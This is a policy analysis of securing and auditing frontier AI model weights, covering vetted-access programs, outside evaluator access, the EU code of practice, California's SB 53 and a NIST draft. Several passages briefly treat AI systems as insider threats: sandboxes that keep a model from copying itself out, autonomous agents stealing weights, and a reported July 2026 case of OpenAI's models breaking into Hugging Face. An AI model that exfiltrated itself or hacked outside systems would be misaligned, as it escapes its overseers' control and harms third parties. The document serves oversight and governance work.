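Some developers now offer their models' most dangerous capabilities only to vetted customers. Hurel and colleagues describe OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, which lets approved security researchers use models that refuse fewer requests. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with a short list of large companies.

Anthropic has since extended vetted access to biology. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The two therefore differ largely in who can access them, and giving Mythos to the wrong applicant would undo much of the protection built into Fable.

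Vetting an organization also reveals little about the individuals inside it. If Anthropic approves a bank, the bank's employees and contractors may all get access, and Anthropic may know none of their names. The April incident began with this kind of indirect access. A vetting program should probably require customers to register each user and remove people who leave, and give an auditor the resulting list.

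### The cost of identity checks

These checks exclude some people who have good reasons to use a model. After uncovering fraud, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because fraudsters had exploited those routes most. But honest students and new companies have the fewest documents to show. A lone researcher who finds flaws in widely used free software may also fail a check that a large bank could pass.

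Governments can also suddenly change who qualifies for access. In June 2026, a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept their preview access, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. ENISA was cut off for reasons unrelated to its conduct, despite its obvious defensive purpose.

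Identity checks also create sensitive records. A provider that stores passports with prompts becomes a more attractive target, and the link between them could expose a journalist's or lawyer's work. Blind signatures like Apple's could let a provider vet customers without learning which of them sent each request. But the provider could no longer link requests from the same account, as Anthropic did to find the distillers.

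*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a compromise Anthropic is trying for business customers. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards combine automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic doesn't keep the customer's data. Software can flag a single dangerous request and then discard the text. Distillation is detectable only across many requests, so a provider would still need to keep some facts about each account, such as payment details, timing and volume. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for most customers. The strictest identity checks make more sense for a model like Mythos, where a single user could do serious harm, than for an ordinary assistant.

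### How much an outside evaluator needs to see

Outside evaluators pose a harder problem because the developer deliberately gives them more access than customers get. They look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and they find more if they can inspect the model's internals.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access:

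| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information provided | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, possibly from a version without refusals | System prompt, list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also token probabilities, some internal activity, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Evaluation methods, performance of filters | A significant jump in ability |
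| AL3 | Full view of internal states and the ability to change them | Full internal test reports, detailed makeup of the training data | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

The risks rise with the level. At AL2, an evaluator may be able to work out parts of the model's secret design from token probabilities. At AL3, the evaluator may learn enough to reconstruct some of the weights.

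AL3 doesn't require the developer to hand over the weight file. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators use the deeper tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, much as Nevo proposed for a company's own researchers. This matters because a developer can't recall weight files once they leak. In 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model as files to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

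Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically, but evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Two evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. An account that expires that quickly is safer for the developer but makes the evaluation shallower. Renewing access after a fresh check would be better than setting one early deadline.

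### RUSI's access-risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts to rate the security risks of each kind of access. "High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" that it meaningfully helps, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. Part of their matrix looks like this:

| Type of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
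|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Tools and connected systems | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Changing a model's internals is the riskiest type of access overall, and sending prompts is among the least risky. Stolen credentials and lingering access make other attacks worse at every level, so the report recommends hardware security keys, automatic expiry, session logs, and a check of the evaluator's own security before access begins.

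The ratings are expert judgments that the report calls indicative, and some look wrong. The matrix gives no rating for stolen credentials under tools and connected systems, although that category includes login tokens and an earlier table in the report lists the risk. It also treats lingering access as irrelevant to someone who can read the weights, though a forgotten account with that access could be disastrous. The report's real-world example of lingering access is a contractor's folder left open to the public, not an evaluator's expired account.

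The matrix's ratings also don't account for what the model can do. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wanted to restrict prompt access itself. A developer using the matrix should therefore raise the ratings for prompt access when a model has dangerous abilities, especially if the evaluator receives a version without refusals.

### The terms for METR and other evaluators in autumn 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they have company computers, office space and internal tools. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

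Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing the withheld information. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

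METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish.

This arrangement doesn't match AL1, AL2 or AL3. METR can question staff and read incident reports, which is more than many model tests require, but it can't see the architecture, which RUSI includes in AL3. The company laptops are a sensible precaution because Anthropic can control which machines connect and cut them off when the work ends. Evaluators are targets too, and METR has reported two incidents of its own, though it believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either.

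In November, OpenAI announced its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if the finding concerns a model that is about to go on sale.

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's final terms are considerably better. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objects that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

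His objection is strongest for distillation, where the evidence is spread over millions of exchanges that METR can't read because they count as customer data. It is weaker for a restricted model like Mythos, because six people could check who has permission to use it, when each permission expires, and whether every vendor account belongs to a named person.

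## What the European code, Californian law and US standards require

METR and the other evaluators see only what developers agree to show them. A government can demand more if a law gives it the power. Three recent texts cover weight security: the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and SP 800-239, a draft from the US standards agency NIST.

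| | EU code | SB 53 | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Anyone who chooses to use it |
| What they must record | Security measures, locations of weights, serious incidents | A framework describing their security practices | Nothing |
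| Who may see it | The EU's AI Office, and the public in summary | The public, apart from redactions | Not applicable |
| Maximum penalty | None in the code, but fines under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | None |
| Status in December 2026 | Published, with the Act enforceable for new models | In force since January 1, 2026 | Draft, with comments closed since September 25 |

### The EU code's security commitments

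The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect them adequately. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns that duty into specific measures. It applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. California's threshold is ten times as high.

Signing the code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way.

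Each signatory to the code first sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The SL5 Standard assumes a far stronger attacker. Signatories must also consider other attackers they expect, but the code doesn't expressly require protection against states.

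An appendix then lists measures for reaching the goal:

| Area | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Stored weights | A registry of every device and location that holds them, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and 256-bit encryption with the keys in a security chip |
| Weights in use | Decryption only into temporary memory, and attested enclaves "as appropriate" |
| Interfaces to the weights | Explicit authorization of each person and program, checked at least every six months, plus code reviews and limits on output |
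| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes that keep a model from copying itself out, and checks for tampered training data |
| Assurance | Frequent red-teaming, integrity tests of staff, and software that detects intruders |

The code counts AI models as possible insiders, a threat that the SL5 draft leaves for later versions. The code also lets signatories replace most of the listed measures with others if they explain why those achieve the same objective.

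For an auditor, the provision on outside security reviews is the weakest. The code calls for them only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and then "as appropriate". A developer with a strong security team could reasonably conclude that it needs none.

A signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time a model goes on sale, although the Office may allow a signatory acting in good faith up to 15 more business days. The report has to describe the Security Goal, every security measure, and how the measures meet the goal. It must also include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Only national security law can justify redactions. For its most capable models, a signatory normally updates the report at least every six months.

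A signatory to the European code must send a first report within five days of learning that its model weights have been stolen. The code's definition of exfiltration covers unauthorized access to weights in secure storage as well as copying, so opening the file without authorization would count even if the intruder copied nothing.

Two limits in the code could leave an investigator without evidence. The code requires developers to keep documents about a model's design and testing for ten years and information about serious incidents for five, but it sets no retention period for ordinary access logs. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are free to download, so a developer may stop applying its security measures to an older model, even if that model's files share a server with newer ones.

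Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to request information, inspect models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until 2027 to comply, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

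### SB 53 and a developer's own promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics. The seventh is their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum standard for those practices and doesn't mention encryption, a registry of copies or a limit on the number of people with access.

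The law also doesn't define "unreleased". The term most naturally means weights that the developer hasn't published, including those of a model sold through an API. But a developer could argue that it covers only models it hasn't yet launched.

The binding requirement is that a developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework says that two people approve every access to the weights, and the developer lets an engineer open the file alone, the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million. If the framework had said only that the developer "restricts access appropriately", the same conduct would be much harder to punish. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer can also weaken a promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

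California's penalties are small compared with Europe's. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1 million per violation in California and $600 million in Europe.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower than the code's. Developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", but a theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign spy agency copied a model and nobody got hurt, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it under this rule. If the stolen model later hurt someone, proving where it came from could be difficult.

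The Californian law's whistleblower protections are more useful here. The company may not retaliate against an employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents who tells the Attorney General that it is breaking its framework. A security engineer is well placed to know whether two people actually approve each access.

None of SB 53's disclosure rules applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, then asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation and to strengthen its cybersecurity requirements. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

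The state used other powers instead. California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for information about cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. In November the state sued, alleging public nuisance and unfair business practices, claims that don't depend on SB 53 (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The Attorney General can demand evidence from a developer, but this demand followed an incident that OpenAI had disclosed itself, and the state would have no such disclosure to act on after a secret theft of weights.

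In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) defends the basic design of SB 53, in which companies choose their own practices and the government checks their claims. Ziosi argues that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to set detailed rules now, and that disclosure will give them evidence for better rules later. The report also says California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

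### NIST's four zones

Neither the code nor SB 53 describes how a data center should be laid out. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, offer a reference architecture, adapted from one for scientific supercomputers:

| Zone | What it contains | What an auditor would look for there |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The gateway for requests, and machines that transfer data in and out | Who used the endpoint, and how much data left |
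| Computing | GPUs, their memory and the networks between them | Which machines held decrypted weights |
| Data storage | Files, databases and object stores | Copies of the weights, including checkpoints |
| Management | Job scheduling, identity management, monitoring and logs | Who changed permissions or records |

An intruder in the management zone may be able to grant access and then alter the evidence. One way in is the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators control a server remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system, so that system's logs may not record what an intruder does through the controller.

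Guo and Tomlinson also warn of distillation through the gateway, tampered hardware and software, and theft by insiders, including autonomous AI agents. A GPU whose memory isn't properly cleared may expose one customer's data to the next. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, its power and cooling, and its staff and suppliers to a separate project.

Guo and Tomlinson's advice on records goes further than the code's. They want operators to log users' requests and the model's answers, keep a history of who accessed each model, and require a person's approval before a model goes into production. They argue that traditional audits, which examine a system at one moment, don't suit data centers where models and data change constantly. Operators would need automatic, real-time logs wherever data moves, without slowing down the computing, which they acknowledge is a major engineering challenge.

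The draft is voluntary guidance for companies. It is meant to prepare for later guidelines, so it has no list of controls that an auditor could test one by one.

### What an inspector would examine

Companies already pay auditors to check them against general security standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that common standards weren't designed for training AI models. These standards don't define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical assets. An auditor following them might therefore treat a checkpoint as an ordinary backup, although it is also a portable copy of the model.

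The think tank also found that inspection points "simply don't exist" in the networks that connect AI chips. Conventional security focuses on traffic entering and leaving a building, while training produces enormous flows between machines inside it. An inspector would have trouble seeing a copy made over those internal networks and would have to rely on controls at each end. The think tank recommends adding AI-specific requirements to NIST's existing catalog, the approach the SL5 Standard takes.

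Other dangerous industries have more experience with inspections. In the 2025 RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies. They concluded that a regime needs a capable overseer, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards. Regimes that were weak in any of these had more frequent security gaps.

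California's SB 53 has an enforcer and penalties but lacks security requirements and routine inspections. The EU code has fairly detailed requirements and a regulator that can ask for evidence, but it relies heavily on developers' own reports about themselves.

Mitch and colleagues then sketched four options for AI:

| Option | How compliance is checked | Strongest sanction | Expected security | Burden on industry |
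|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | Government inspections and penetration tests | Suspension of operations | High | High |
| Approval to sell to federal agencies | Periodic audits by an outside assessor | Loss of approval | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Outside audits, reviewed by an industry committee | Loss of certification | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | No common standard to check | None | Low | Low |

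These ratings are judgments about regimes that don't exist yet. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one option for every case, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think the models are. Strict rules could hold back innovation and keep small companies out of the market, but only the first option would cover every high-risk developer and could realistically require protection against state attackers.

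An inspector with those powers should probably start by searching for copies of the weights that the developer's registry omits. The inspector could then pick several accesses from the log, ask to see who approved them, and try to open the weights from a machine that shouldn't have access. A written report can't replace this last test, because it describes only how the developer believes its system works.

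### One weight file in November

Suppose an inspector asks a developer to show that only approved machines read the file model-7 in November 2026. SB 53 requires none of the necessary records by name, although any that the developer promises in its framework become binding. The other two texts cover some of them:

| Record | EU code | NIST draft (advice only) |
|---|---|---|
| Every location that holds a copy of the file | Required | Not mentioned |
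| A hash that ties the name model-7 to exact contents | Not mentioned | Partly, through version histories |
| Approved machines, with the date of each change | Partly: authorized people and programs, checked every six months | Partly: authorization of every device, but no dated list |
| Every read, with the time and the machine | Partly: alerts for copies to unmanaged devices | Recommended |
| Each release of the decryption key, with the attestation report | Partly: attested hardware "as appropriate" | Partly: describes the hardware but not the record |
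| The volume of data that left the network | Partly: output limits and intrusion detection | Partly: monitoring and logs at transfer points |
| Proof that nobody deleted or changed log entries | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The developer produces a log of 412 reads by 40 machines, all of which are on the approved list it prints in December. But one machine read the file on November 14 and was not approved until November 20. Detecting this violation requires a dated history of changes to the list, which the printout doesn't include. The code's six-monthly check might not catch the violation either, since the check could have taken place in August.

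The inspector also has to establish that the log is complete. If an outside party had saved the root of the log's Merkle tree each day, the inspector could detect deleted entries, but finding an unregistered copy would require searching the storage systems. If the developer keeps its access logs for only two weeks, the evidence for most of November will be gone by December.

The AI Office could request evidence that a signatory follows the code, and California's Attorney General could issue a subpoena. None of the three texts gives customers a right to these records, and an outside evaluator sees them only if its agreement with the developer allows it.

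### How much to publish

Developers, regulators and the public don't need the same level of detail. The argument for publishing more is that promises are hard to enforce if nobody can read them. Under SB 53, outsiders can compare a developer's framework with those of its rivals, notice when a promise disappears, and ask why. The California Legislature found that companies' voluntary reports had been inconsistent and sometimes insufficient. Publicity can also serve as a penalty. Mitch and colleagues include public disclosure of noncompliance among the sanctions for mandatory standards and industry certification.

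The case against publishing a detailed account of a company's defenses is that it would help a thief. If a developer published the outgoing traffic rate that triggers its alarm, an intruder could copy the weights just below that rate. A list of servers awaiting a security update would help even more. The same California law addresses this risk by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law and letting developers redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The EU code similarly lets developers remove sensitive details from the summaries they publish.

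The two sides disagree less about some facts than others. Publishing the design of a control usually adds little risk if the control is sound, and Apple's experience suggests that outsiders can find flaws the company missed. Publishing a control's current weaknesses or alarm settings is much riskier. A developer could reveal that two people must approve each access, how many exceptions it made last year, and who audited the count, without naming a server. The public would learn more from this than from a general promise to follow best practices, and a thief would gain little.

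Under SB 53, the developer decides what to redact. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years, but the Attorney General would have to investigate to find out whether the reasons were honest. Developers could make such an investigation more reliable by publishing a hash of the unredacted document when they release the public version, so that a court could later confirm that the original hadn't changed.

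Giving the full text only to a regulator solves part of the problem but creates another copy to protect. An AI Office archive of Model Reports would describe the defenses of most leading Western developers in one place. The code allows developers to submit reports through a secure channel that the office chooses, and SB 53 requires California's emergency office to restrict reports on internal use to staff who need them. Neither text requires the regulator to show anyone outside that its access controls worked.
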